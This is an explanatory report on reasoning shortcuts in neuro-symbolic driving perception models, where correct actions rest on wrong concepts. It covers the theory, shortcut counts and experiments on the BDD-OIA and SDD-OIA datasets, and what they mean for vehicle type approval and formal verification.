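# Shortcut learning in automated driving perception and scenario-based type approval

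## Background on driving perception and vehicle approval

An automated vehicle has to identify what is on the road before it decides what to do, and it can make the right decision even when it has misidentified what is there. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of research on models that combine neural networks with logical rules, gives a simplified, hypothetical example. A pedestrian is crossing in front of a car, and there is no traffic light in sight. The car's perception software reports a red light and no pedestrian. The car still stops, because its rule is to stop for either.

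The mistake matters once anything else depends on the "pedestrian" label. Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the car an extra rule for emergencies: if there is an emergency and no pedestrians are on the street, it may proceed. A car that reports people as red lights will apply this rule with a person in front of it and drive on. The error also makes explanations wrong, because an engineer who checks why the car stopped will find a red light that was never there. It also undermines formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model meets a stated requirement. A proof that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road would concern the model's "pedestrian" output. If this output stays off when people are present, the proof can succeed without covering any real people.

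### From image to action

The models in this example are neuro-symbolic, which means they combine a neural network with logical rules. The network, called the concept extractor, takes the camera image and estimates how likely it is that each concept on a short list is present. Concepts are human-readable facts about the scene, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". A fixed set of logical rules, called the rule layer, then uses the concepts to derive a driving action, such as "stop" or "go". These actions are the labels, the machine-learning term for the answers a model learns to give.

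Marconato and colleagues use an example with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and the rule that the vehicle must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. For one image, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light. If the model treats these as independent, the probability that neither a red light nor a pedestrian is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Swapping the probabilities for the red light and the pedestrian gives the same result. The rule depends only on whether at least one of the two is present, so the action does not show which one the model reported.

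In the strictest designs, the rule layer gives zero probability to any action that would break the rule. If such a model detects a red light, it cannot choose to go, which is a large part of its appeal for safety-critical uses. However, the guarantee covers only the step from concepts to action. The network still has to learn to recognize concepts such as pedestrians in images, and what it learns depends on the training data.

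Developers can train the model on actions alone, with each image labelled only "stop" or "go". Training then adjusts the extractor until the model gives the right action as often as possible. Alternatively, developers can use concept supervision, in which people also mark the objects in each image so that training penalises a missed pedestrian even when the action was right. This is expensive, and developers of neuro-symbolic models usually do without it. With actions alone, "pedestrian" is just a name that an engineer gave to one of the network's outputs. People can easily assume that the output means what its name suggests, because it would in a hand-written logic program.

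### Shortcuts

The underlying problem also occurs outside driving. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a range of known failures as shortcut learning, in which a model learns a cue that gives right answers in training but is not the feature its designers intended. In one example, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia.

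The usual kind of test would not have exposed this, because developers normally split their data at random into training and test sets, and a cue that works in one will generally work in the other. Geirhos and colleagues argue that telling a shortcut from the intended solution requires out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from those in training, such as scans from a new hospital. They also do not expect larger datasets to solve the problem. Most additional photographs of cows, for example, would still show them on grass.

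A reasoning shortcut is a shortcut in which the labels are right and obey the rules but the concepts behind them are wrong. It can be harder to detect from the answers alone than the pneumonia shortcut. The pneumonia network began to fail at new hospitals, but a car that consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights can keep choosing the right action in new towns and weather as long as the rule stays the same, because the swap never changes the action the rule requires. Finding the error requires changing the rule or inspecting the concepts themselves.

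### Type approval and self-certification

Countries differ in whether anyone outside the company inspects such a system before it goes on sale. Europe, Japan and other parties to a 1958 United Nations agreement use type approval, in which a manufacturer submits a type of vehicle, or a system such as the brakes, and an approval authority confirms that it meets the technical rules before the manufacturer may sell it. The agreement also provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals. In the European Union, a single law, Regulation 2018/858, governs the approval of all new vehicles. It incorporates the UN regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025).

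In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not approve vehicle types in advance, but it can test vehicles already on the market and order recalls.

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first international rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). One of the texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to the type-approval system and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. A companion text, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries outside that agreement, including the United States.

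Both texts concern the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is active. Cruise control that needs a driver to keep watching the road is not an ADS. An ADS only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for, such as city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The system should not drive outside its ODD, and a failure inside the ODD is a failure of the system.

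The manufacturer also has to produce a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft technical regulation, describes the safety case as the way a manufacturer organises its demonstration that it has defined its safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. It is difficult to judge how much validation is sufficient.

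### From counting miles to testing scenarios

The most obvious evidence of safety would be a long record of driving without serious accidents, but serious accidents are rare even with humans at the wheel. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long the record would have to be, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A vehicle with exactly this death rate has a probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of driving one mile without a death, and Rⁿ of driving n miles without one. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a vehicle is safer than this has to drive it without a death until Rⁿ falls to 5%, because a vehicle no better than the average human driver would have at most a 5% chance of such a record.

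Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Demonstrating safety by test driving alone would take 275 million miles without a single death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths do occur and the tester wants to measure their rate to within 20%, the distance grows to 8.8 billion miles and the time to about 400 years.

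The distances now seem less unrealistic. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides independent support. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. These results are compatible with the 2016 calculation that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates if the vehicles performed perfectly. Deaths are harder to assess, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

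Mileage can provide a good deal of evidence about a fleet already in service, but it is much less useful to an authority that must decide before sale, when the record does not yet exist. Waymo describes its crash figures as retrospective and uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready. Driving is also an inefficient way to look for a particular weakness, since most miles are uneventful.

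*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argues that validating highly automated vehicles by distance driven is uneconomic, and proposes deliberately choosing and varying the test situations instead. A scenario here is a description of a traffic situation, including the road, actors and events, and the paper distinguishes three levels of detail.

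A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a marked crossing while the automated vehicle approaches along a straight street. Experts can discuss it and use it early in development to look for hazards. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. The vehicle's speed might lie between 20 and 50 km/h, the pedestrian's walking speed between 0.8 and 2 metres per second, and the vehicle's distance from the crossing when the pedestrian steps out between 15 and 60 metres. Engineers can also specify how often each value occurs in real traffic, or conditions that link one quantity to another. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, such as 40 km/h, 1.4 metres per second and 30 metres. Only a concrete scenario is exact enough to run in a simulator or on a test track.

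The scheme is still in use. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that one car manufacturer used it to write logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, based on a UN regulation. Its weak point is the step from logical to concrete scenarios. Ten values for each of the three quantities in the crossing example give 1,000 concrete scenarios, and a more realistic description with ten quantities gives ten billion. Testers therefore pick representative values, such as those at the edges of the ranges. Menzel and colleagues accept that this produces test cases systematically, but point out that it does not provide a way to determine how much testing is enough for meaningful coverage.

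*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. For the crossing, the criterion might be that the vehicle stops before it reaches the pedestrian's path. Stopping from 40 km/h in 30 metres, with no reaction delay, takes a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle braking.

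A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light can brake at the same moment and stop in the same place as a car that recognises the pedestrian, and so pass the test. The other 999 versions of the scenario may not expose the mistake, because they vary speeds and distances but not the rule being tested. It is therefore unclear whether a test of behaviour can reveal that a vehicle has the wrong concepts.

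## How a model can follow every rule with the wrong concepts

Training on actions alone has the same limitation as a braking test, and the formula that training maximises shows why.

### The training objective

We can simplify the example by leaving out the green light. The model then has only two concepts, red light and pedestrian, and the car may go if neither is present. A scene can contain neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. Researchers call each combination a concept vector and write it as c. They write x for the camera image, y for the action and K (for "knowledge") for the rules.

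The concept extractor computes p(c | x), the probability of each concept vector given the image. With the earlier probabilities, 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, "red light only" gets 0.72, "both" gets 0.18, "pedestrian only" gets 0.02 and "neither" gets 0.08. The rule layer then adds up the probabilities of all the vectors that lead to a given action:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

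The factor p(y | c; K) is 1 if the rules derive action y from vector c, and 0 otherwise. Three of the vectors lead to "stop", and their probabilities add up to 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92, the same as before. This sum is used by DeepProbLog, which Marconato and colleagues describe in their 2026 overview as perhaps the best-known system of this type.

Training adjusts the extractor to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the average of log p(y | x; K) over the training images and their correct actions. Its highest possible value is zero, reached when the model gives the correct action a probability of 1 on every image. For an image labelled "stop", the probabilities of the three "stop" vectors only need to add up to 1, and it doesn't matter how they are divided. The true concepts do not appear in the formula, so identifying them correctly does not in itself raise the log-likelihood. Marconato,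 Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) also argue in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* that if several concept vectors lead to the correct label, training does not favour the true one.

Training can even entrench an early mistake. Suppose the image in the example really shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. Gradient ascent, the usual training method, changes each of the network's raw scores in proportion to how much a small increase in that score would raise the likelihood, which here is the probability of "stop". With standard logistic outputs, these effects are proportional to the current probabilities, 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, so the red-light score rises 4.5 times as much as the pedestrian score. Training on this image therefore widens the wrong concept's lead. Only images labelled "go" push either score down, and those images contain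 no pedestrians.

The objective trains the model to distinguish a clear road from one with some reason to stop, but it doesn't determine which reason the model outputs.

### Other ways of building in the rules

Not every neuro-symbolic model sums probabilities in this way. The three best-studied alternatives differ in where they use the rules.

The semantic loss turns the rules into a penalty during training. One network predicts both the concepts and the action, and the penalty grows as the network gives less probability to concept vectors that fit the correct action. After training, the network predicts the action directly, without using the rules. This makes it fast, but it isn't guaranteed to obey the rules on new images.

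Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, a system called fuzzy logic. Most of them compute the truth value of "a or b" as a + b − ab. Training pushes the concepts towards values that make the rules as true as possible, given the correct action. To choose an action, the model takes the most probable concept vector and finds the action that best satisfies the rules.

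Given the correct action, abductive learning finds the concept vector that would explain that action and is closest to the extractor's current prediction. It then trains the extractor on that vector as if it were the truth. If the image shows a pedestrian but the extractor predicts a red light, "red light" already explains the correct action, "stop". The wrong prediction therefore becomes the training target, which reinforces the mistake.

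These designs can behave differently when the extractor's output is uncertain. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "red light only" and "pedestrian only". A probabilistic layer that can represent these as mutually exclusive cases gives "stop" a probability of 1, since both require stopping. The fuzzy formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Because this is below 1, training would continue to change the extractor.

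The differences disappear when the extractor is certain. If it gives all the probability to a single concept vector, the rule-based layers all follow ordinary logic and derive the same action, and the semantic loss penalty falls to zero whenever that vector fits the correct action. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to prove that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks have the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the model reports one wrong concept vector with certainty for a given kind of scene. The 2026 overview extends the conclusion to abductive learning. A developer therefore cannot avoid these shortcuts by switching between the four designs.

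### Counting the shortcuts

Shortcuts are easier to study without the images. Let g stand for the true concept vector of a scene, as opposed to the vector c that the model reports. A concept remapping, written α, is the function that gives the reported vector for each true one. Marconato and colleagues define it by averaging the extractor's output f(x) over all the images that share the same true concepts:

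α(g) = E[f(x)], with x drawn from the images whose true concepts are g

For a deterministic shortcut, the remapping is a lookup table with one reported vector for each true vector. If the model has the right concepts, the remapping is the identity, so every reported vector equals the true one.

The 2023 paper gives a formula for the number of these tables that produce perfect labels. It relies on two simplifying assumptions: an image settles which concepts are present, and the concepts settle which label is correct. Write β(c) for the label that the rules derive from the concept vector c. The theorem then gives the number of deterministic remappings with the highest possible likelihood as

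N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G)}

Here A is the set of remappings that the extractor can learn, and supp(G) is the set of true concept combinations in the training data. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the remappings in A that lead to the correct label for every combination in the data. The identity is always counted, so the number of shortcuts is N − 1.

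N is quicker to calculate if every combination occurs in the data and the extractor can learn any remapping. Each true vector that means "stop" can then map to any vector that means "stop", independently of the others. A label shared by n vectors therefore contributes a factor of nⁿ, and N is the product of these factors over all labels.

In the example with two concepts, each of the four true vectors could map to any of four reported ones, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. Three vectors mean "stop", and each can map only to one of those three, which allows 3³ = 27 combinations. Only "neither" means "go", so it must map to itself. This gives N = 27 × 1 = 27. One of these remappings is the identity and the other 26 are shortcuts. The table shows two of the shortcuts.

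| True scene | Correct action | Report under shortcut A | Report under shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only | Pedestrian only |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Red light only |
| Both | Stop | Red light only | Both |

Shortcut A uses the red-light output for everything that requires stopping and never reports a pedestrian. Shortcut B swaps the two concepts. Both lead to the correct action in all four rows.

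N grows very quickly as concepts are added. If the model also reports green lights and the rule stays the same, six of the eight concept vectors mean "stop" and two mean "go", so N is 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624. Marconato and colleagues also calculated N for BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam frames that people have annotated with four driving actions and 21 concepts. Their result is a product of large powers, including 280²⁸⁰, and has more than 900 digits.

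These counts of possible solutions do not give the chance that training will end in one of them, so a share of 26 out of 27 does not mean that 96% of trained models have a shortcut. Some remappings may be much easier to learn than others. Pedestrians and traffic lights look quite different, which might help a network keep them apart, but a single detector for "something to stop for" might also be simpler to learn. Only experiments, not the theorem, can show how often shortcuts occur.

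The two assumptions are also idealised. Marconato and colleagues consider them reasonable for common research data sets, including BDD-OIA, but on a real street a parked van can hide a pedestrian, so the image does not show whether one is there. The exact count no longer applies in such cases. Wrong concepts can still achieve the highest likelihood, because the proof of that does not need either assumption.

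### Why more data does not help

When a model has learned the wrong thing, collecting more images adds a new condition in the counting formula only if the images contain a combination of concepts that the data lack. If the data already include pedestrians without red lights, a million more photographs of that combination add no new condition.

Adding scenes with a missing combination does add a condition. If the training images never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the model can report any of the four combinations for such scenes instead of only three, so N rises from 27 to 3 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 36. Adding the missing scenes brings N back down to 27, but it cannot fall further this way because the training images then cover every combination.

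Marconato and colleagues give a starker example in the 2023 paper. A model receives three bits, each 0 or 1, and has to determine whether the number of ones is odd. Each answer is correct for four of the eight possible inputs, so N is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 even though the training set contains every possible input. When they trained models on this task without extra restrictions on the network, every model that reached near-perfect accuracy had learned a shortcut.

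In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. The 2026 overview proves that the concept extractor is not identifiable when the rules lead from different concepts to the same label. If two concept vectors lead to the same action, an otherwise correct extractor that reports the second wherever the first is true produces the same actions as the correct extractor, so it has the same likelihood on any amount of data.

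Driving rules nearly always have this property, because there are many more situations than actions. Two yes-or-no concepts give four combinations for two actions. BDD-OIA's 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million combinations, although some are contradictory, while its four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule "ambiguous" if it permits shortcuts even when the training set contains every combination of concepts and labels. Both driving tasks in the suite have ambiguous rules.

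The overview also reports a measure of this ambiguity that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. For each label, they count the concept vectors that the label rules out, then average over the labels in the data. In the two-concept example, "go" rules out three vectors and "stop" rules out one. If half of the images are labelled "stop", the average is 2. The maximum is 3, which would mean that every label points to a single vector. They proved that whenever the average is below the maximum and the extractor can learn any function, some extractor makes no errors on the labels while its error on the concepts is unlimited. They measure the concept error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true concepts, so it grows without limit as the model becomes certain of the wrong ones.

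### When training does find the right concepts

There is also a positive result. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove that if the number of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every model that reaches the highest possible likelihood has learned the true concepts. As the overview states the theorem for models with fixed rules, it needs four assumptions:

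- The correct label depends on the image only through the true concepts.
- The image settles which concepts are present.
- The concepts settle which label is correct.
- Mixing two concept vectors that lead to different labels never makes the model more confident of a label, or even as confident, as the better of the two would on its own.

The last assumption, extremality, excludes shortcuts that depend on uncertainty. In the driving example, "red light only" gives "stop" a probability of 1, and "neither" gives "go" a probability of 1. An even mixture of the two gives each action a probability of 0.5, which lowers the likelihood of the correct action. The assumption holds for probabilistic rule layers such as DeepProbLog's and for the usual forms of fuzzy logic.

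Because of the theorem, developers can use the count to test a task before training a model on it. If the count is zero, they have good reason to expect label training alone to produce the right concepts, as long as training succeeds. If it is 26, the theorem gives no such assurance, and they would first have to change the task or the model, or check the concepts directly. Real training also stops a little short of the highest likelihood, and this version of the theorem does not cover that case.

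So far the rules have been fixed in advance. Some models also learn the rule layer, and Bortolotti and colleagues show that this gives them more ways to go wrong. In one of their examples, a model must determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It trains only on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs. The model can reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, which are 0, 0 and 1, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call this combination of wrong concepts and a wrong rule a joint reasoning shortcut.

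If the model may choose any remapping and any rule from the four concept vectors to the two actions, their counting formula gives 216 pairs of remapping and rule that produce perfect labels for the red light and the pedestrian. Eight of these pairs are harmless, because they differ from the intended solution only in the order of the concepts or in whether 0 or 1 means "present". When the model learns its own rules, its concepts have no names, so these differences do not matter as long as its rule makes up for them. The other 208 pairs are joint shortcuts. Writing the traffic rules by hand reduces the number of shortcuts considerably but still leaves 26.

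### The four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes, and each of them corresponds to a part of the counting formula.

The rules matter most because they determine β, and so how many concept vectors share a label. The 2026 overview contrasts two rules for a pair of concepts with values 0 and 1. Under "first or second", three of the four vectors have the same label, as in the driving example. Under the rule that the label equals twice the first concept plus the second, the four vectors have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every label identifies its vector and there are no shortcuts. The same would be true for a car that had to respond differently to each of the four traffic situations. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetry in the constraints. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian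 or red light", so swapping the two concepts leaves every label unchanged, and the result is shortcut B. Ruling out such swaps is necessary but not sufficient, since shortcut A, for example, merges the concepts instead of swapping them.

The training data determine supp(G), the set of combinations the model has to get right. Gaps in the data allow more shortcuts, as the increase from 27 to 36 showed.

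Training minimises a loss, which determines what counts as a success. With labels alone, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, and a remapping passes if its actions are correct. A loss that also penalised wrong concepts would rule out some of the remappings that now pass.

The last cause is the family of functions the network can learn, which determines the set A. A large network that processes the whole image and predicts all the concepts together can in principle learn any of the 256 remappings, because any part of the image can affect any concept. A more restricted network can learn fewer remappings, which may exclude some shortcuts.

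Developers can address each cause, but the costs vary widely. The causes also interact, so ambiguous rules do not always lead to shortcuts. A rule that is unsafe for other networks may be safe for one that handles each concept separately.

### What goes wrong when the concepts matter

A shortcut does no harm as long as the model only chooses actions under the rule it was trained on. Marconato and colleagues say explicitly that shortcuts do not make these models unusable, since the labels can be just as accurate and still obey the rules. Shortcuts cause problems when people use the concepts for anything else.

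In the 2023 paper's version of the emergency example, an autonomous ambulance reuses the extractor from an ordinary car. The ambulance is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. With shortcut A or B, it drives at a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road, even though the new rule is correct and the rule layer applies it correctly.

Not all of the shortcuts are this dangerous. Of the 26 in the two-concept example, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one type of scene. Another eight would only make it stop unnecessarily at red lights. The remaining three would still give the correct action in every scene, because they are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present. The original car's accuracy doesn't indicate which group its extractor belongs to, since all 26 had perfect label accuracy before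 the rule changed.

The ambulance is a thought experiment, and a real developer would presumably test an emergency mode with pedestrians before using it. Such a test could reveal the mistake because the new rule treats the two concepts differently. Before testing, however, the developer cannot conclude from a long record of correct driving under the old rule that the extractor will work under the new one, even if the roads, weather and pedestrians are the same.

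Further training can also spread the error. The overview describes a model with the same confusion that then learns about stop signs and a new rule to stop for them. It may start treating stop signs and red lights as the same thing, because its red-light output already responds to more than red lights.

Explanations fail in a less obvious way, because correcting them can make the model's action unsafe. One advantage of explicit concepts is that a person can correct them and have the rule layer recompute the action. Suppose a model with shortcut A reports a red light in a scene with a pedestrian and no traffic light, and an engineer reviewing the scene switches that concept off. The correction is accurate, but the false red light was the model's only reason to stop, so its action changes from "stop" to "go".

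Formal verification can only refer to the model's "pedestrian" output, so it may not test the extractor at all. In a model with a strict rule layer, the action is "stop" by construction whenever that output is on. This holds for the identity and for all 26 shortcuts, so proving this property gives no information about which of them the model has learned.

Engineers can also use a concept extractor to verify a different network, such as one that maps images directly to steering and braking and has no "pedestrian" output. In the method Marconato and colleagues describe, engineers write the requirement in terms of concepts, take the definitions of those concepts from a trained extractor, which may come from a third party, and translate everything into logic that software can check. If the extractor has learned shortcut B, the software will check whether the network brakes for red lights. A network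 could then pass and still fail to brake for people, even though the proof contained no logical error.

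## What experiments on driving images have found

Researchers looking for reasoning shortcuts in trained driving models have mainly used two image datasets, one of real streets and one of computer-generated scenes.

### The BDD-OIA dataset

Xu and colleagues released BDD-OIA, a collection of annotated dashcam frames, in 2020. Its four actions are moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Bortolotti and colleagues include the dataset in their benchmark suite, rsbench, and count 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

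Nine of the 21 concepts concern moving forward or stopping: green light, red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle, clear road, and "follow" (there is traffic ahead to follow). The other twelve describe the left and right sides of the scene, such as whether there is a lane to turn into or a solid line in the way.

The main rules for moving forward and stopping are short:

- green light or follow or clear road ⇒ move forward
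- red light or stop sign or obstacle ⇒ stop
- stop ⇒ do not move forward

Cars, people, riders and other objects in the way all count as obstacles, and the road is clear if there are none. Any one of six concepts is therefore enough reason to stop.

The models in these experiments were partly pretrained. Marconato and colleagues explain in the BEARS paper that they first passed each frame through Faster R-CNN, an object detector already trained on everyday photographs and driving images with labelled objects. Another pretrained layer turned the result into 2,048 numbers. Only the small network that converted these numbers into concepts learned from the driving actions.

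### Action scores and concept scores

The researchers score both actions and concepts with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). For pedestrians, for example, precision is the share of the model's "pedestrian" reports that match a human mark, and recall is the share of the human marks that the model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers average it over the four actions or the 21 concepts.

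Experiments in the 2023 paper that introduced the counting theorem compared several models on BDD-OIA. They used DeepProbLog because it was the only design considered that guarantees that the actions obey the rules. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Model | Trained on | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with an entropy penalty | Actions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
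| DeepProbLog | Actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with an entropy penalty | Actions and concepts | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Separate concept extractor, with the rules added afterwards | Concepts | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Actions and concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy penalty discourages a model from giving the same concept values for every image. A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first, but it learns the step from concepts to actions instead of using written rules.

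The two DeepProbLog models trained only on actions have the highest action scores in the table and the lowest concept scores. Adding concept supervision to plain DeepProbLog raised its concept score by 21 points and lowered its action score by about 3. A developer without concept labels would have to choose between these models by their action scores, and would therefore choose one with poor concepts.

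Over the ten runs of plain DeepProbLog, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the action score and 6.2 points for the concept score. The models had almost the same action scores but had learned noticeably different concepts, as one would expect if the actions do not determine the concepts.

In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues repeated the DeepProbLog experiment in 2024 and found an action score of 72 and a concept score of 34. They also measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The error was 8 percentage points for actions and 84 for concepts. An engineer could not have relied on low confidence to find the bad concepts, because the model was usually confident in them.

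*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports an even lower concept score of 8, with a standard deviation of 13, for its DeepProbLog baseline on the same dataset. Differences in implementation or in the method of averaging may explain part of the gap. Concept scores were low in all three experiments, but they vary too much for any one score to be safely treated as a property of DeepProbLog.

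### Which concepts the models confused

Papers on this subject usually illustrate the problem with a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The rules of BDD-OIA allow this confusion, but the published scores do not show how often it happened. The 2023 paper compared whole combinations of concepts and found a cruder error, in which DeepProbLog predicted the same combination for some actions regardless of what the annotators had marked. This is closer to shortcut A in the earlier example, where the model uses one concept for every reason to stop, than to shortcut B, where it swaps two concepts.

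Bortolotti and colleagues measure this with concept collapse. If the test data contain m combinations of concepts and the model only ever outputs p of them, the collapse is 1 − p/m. Shortcut A produces two of the four possible combinations, so its collapse is 50%. Shortcut B produces all four, so its collapse is zero, even though it gets the pedestrian and the red light wrong whenever only one of them is present. High collapse is a warning sign, but a model can get the concepts wrong without it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's baseline had a collapse of 82% on BDD-OIA.

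### Problems with the concept labels

A concept score measures agreement with human labels, and the labels in BDD-OIA do not cover everything visible. Marconato and colleagues describe them as explanations for the chosen actions, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia as the reasons behind each action. Someone explaining why a car should stop at a red light may not mention a pedestrian who is also in view, and a model that correctly reports the pedestrian would then lose points.

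The effect could be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 frames that show a pedestrian, suppose the annotators mark only 60 because a red light was the main reason to stop in the other 40. A perfect detector would report all 100, so it would have 100% recall but 60% precision, for an F1 score of 75%. The published experiments do not establish how many visible pedestrians are unmarked.

The rules also make more sense if the concepts stand for reasons to go or stop. When the light is green and a person is on the crossing, the first rule requires the car to go and the second requires it to stop, but the third forbids that combination. Giving stopping priority would avoid the contradiction. So would marking "green light" only when the light is the reason to go, but then the marks would no longer describe everything in the scene.

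The 2023 paper found many frames in which turning left was a correct action but the annotators had wrongly marked the concepts needed to justify it as absent. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to report these concepts as absent too. The versions with concept supervision learned this from the incorrect labels.

This makes the gap between 39 and 60 difficult to interpret. Models with concept supervision scored about 60 on the same imperfect marks, so a score as low as 39 was not inevitable. But those models could also learn the annotators' habits, such as leaving out a pedestrian when there is a red light. A model trained only on actions could not learn these habits and would lose points for correctly reporting something the annotators had left out. Some of the 21-point difference may therefore come from learning the annotators' habits, but the data do not show how much.

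The collapse is harder to attribute to labelling errors. If annotators gave different reasons for stopping in different frames and the model always gave the same one, missing labels cannot fully explain the result. The models' action scores were only about 70, so they also made ordinary mistakes that led to wrong actions. The low concept scores reflect the collapse, these mistakes and errors in the labels.

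Handwritten digits provide a cleaner comparison, because there is little doubt about which digit an image shows. In one experiment in the BEARS paper, DeepProbLog learned to add pairs of digits from just four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model can get all four right even if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. DeepProbLog gave the correct sum for 98% of test images of these pairs but identified only 43% of the digits. On new pairs of the same digits, it was right only 6% of the time. Annotation errors cannot explain that result, so there is good reason to think shortcuts also contribute to the low scores on BDD-OIA.

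### Computer-generated street scenes

Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA to study the problem with known concepts. It has the same actions and concepts as BDD-OIA and by default the same rules, but its images are three-dimensional traffic scenes made with the graphics program Blender. The generator selects the actions and a combination of concepts that leads to them under the rules, then renders a scene with those concepts. The labels therefore come from the scene's specification instead of an annotator's judgement. Researchers can also choose which combinations to use for training and which to keep for testing, which is hardly possible with a fixed set of dashcam frames.

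The researchers trained five types of model ten times each. Two of them, DeepProbLog and a logic tensor network, were neuro-symbolic. The third was a concept bottleneck model, which also received labels for nine concepts, such as "person" and "red light", on about 700 images. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a network that used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. These two do not output concepts, so the researchers looked for patterns in their internal activity that corresponded to each concept. That method can add noise, which makes their concept and collapse figures less certain.

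| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Action F1 in the ambulance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 86% | 62 |
| Logic tensor network | 82 | 46 | 81% | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 68% | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 44 | 43% | 47 |
| Network with CLIP features | 90 | 43 | 23% | 81 |

DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network again predicted actions much better than concepts. Here the gap cannot be due to annotators explaining an action and leaving out the rest of the scene. The models may still have missed some objects for ordinary reasons, such as their small size in the image, but the very high collapse suggests that they used a few combinations of concepts to stand for many.

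### The ambulance test

The last column of the table reports results from a test based on the ambulance thought experiment. The researchers added an "emergency" variable that switches the model from the original rules to the ambulance's, and they also changed the rules for turning. The test uses the same concepts, so a neuro-symbolic model with the right concepts should handle it once it has the new rules.

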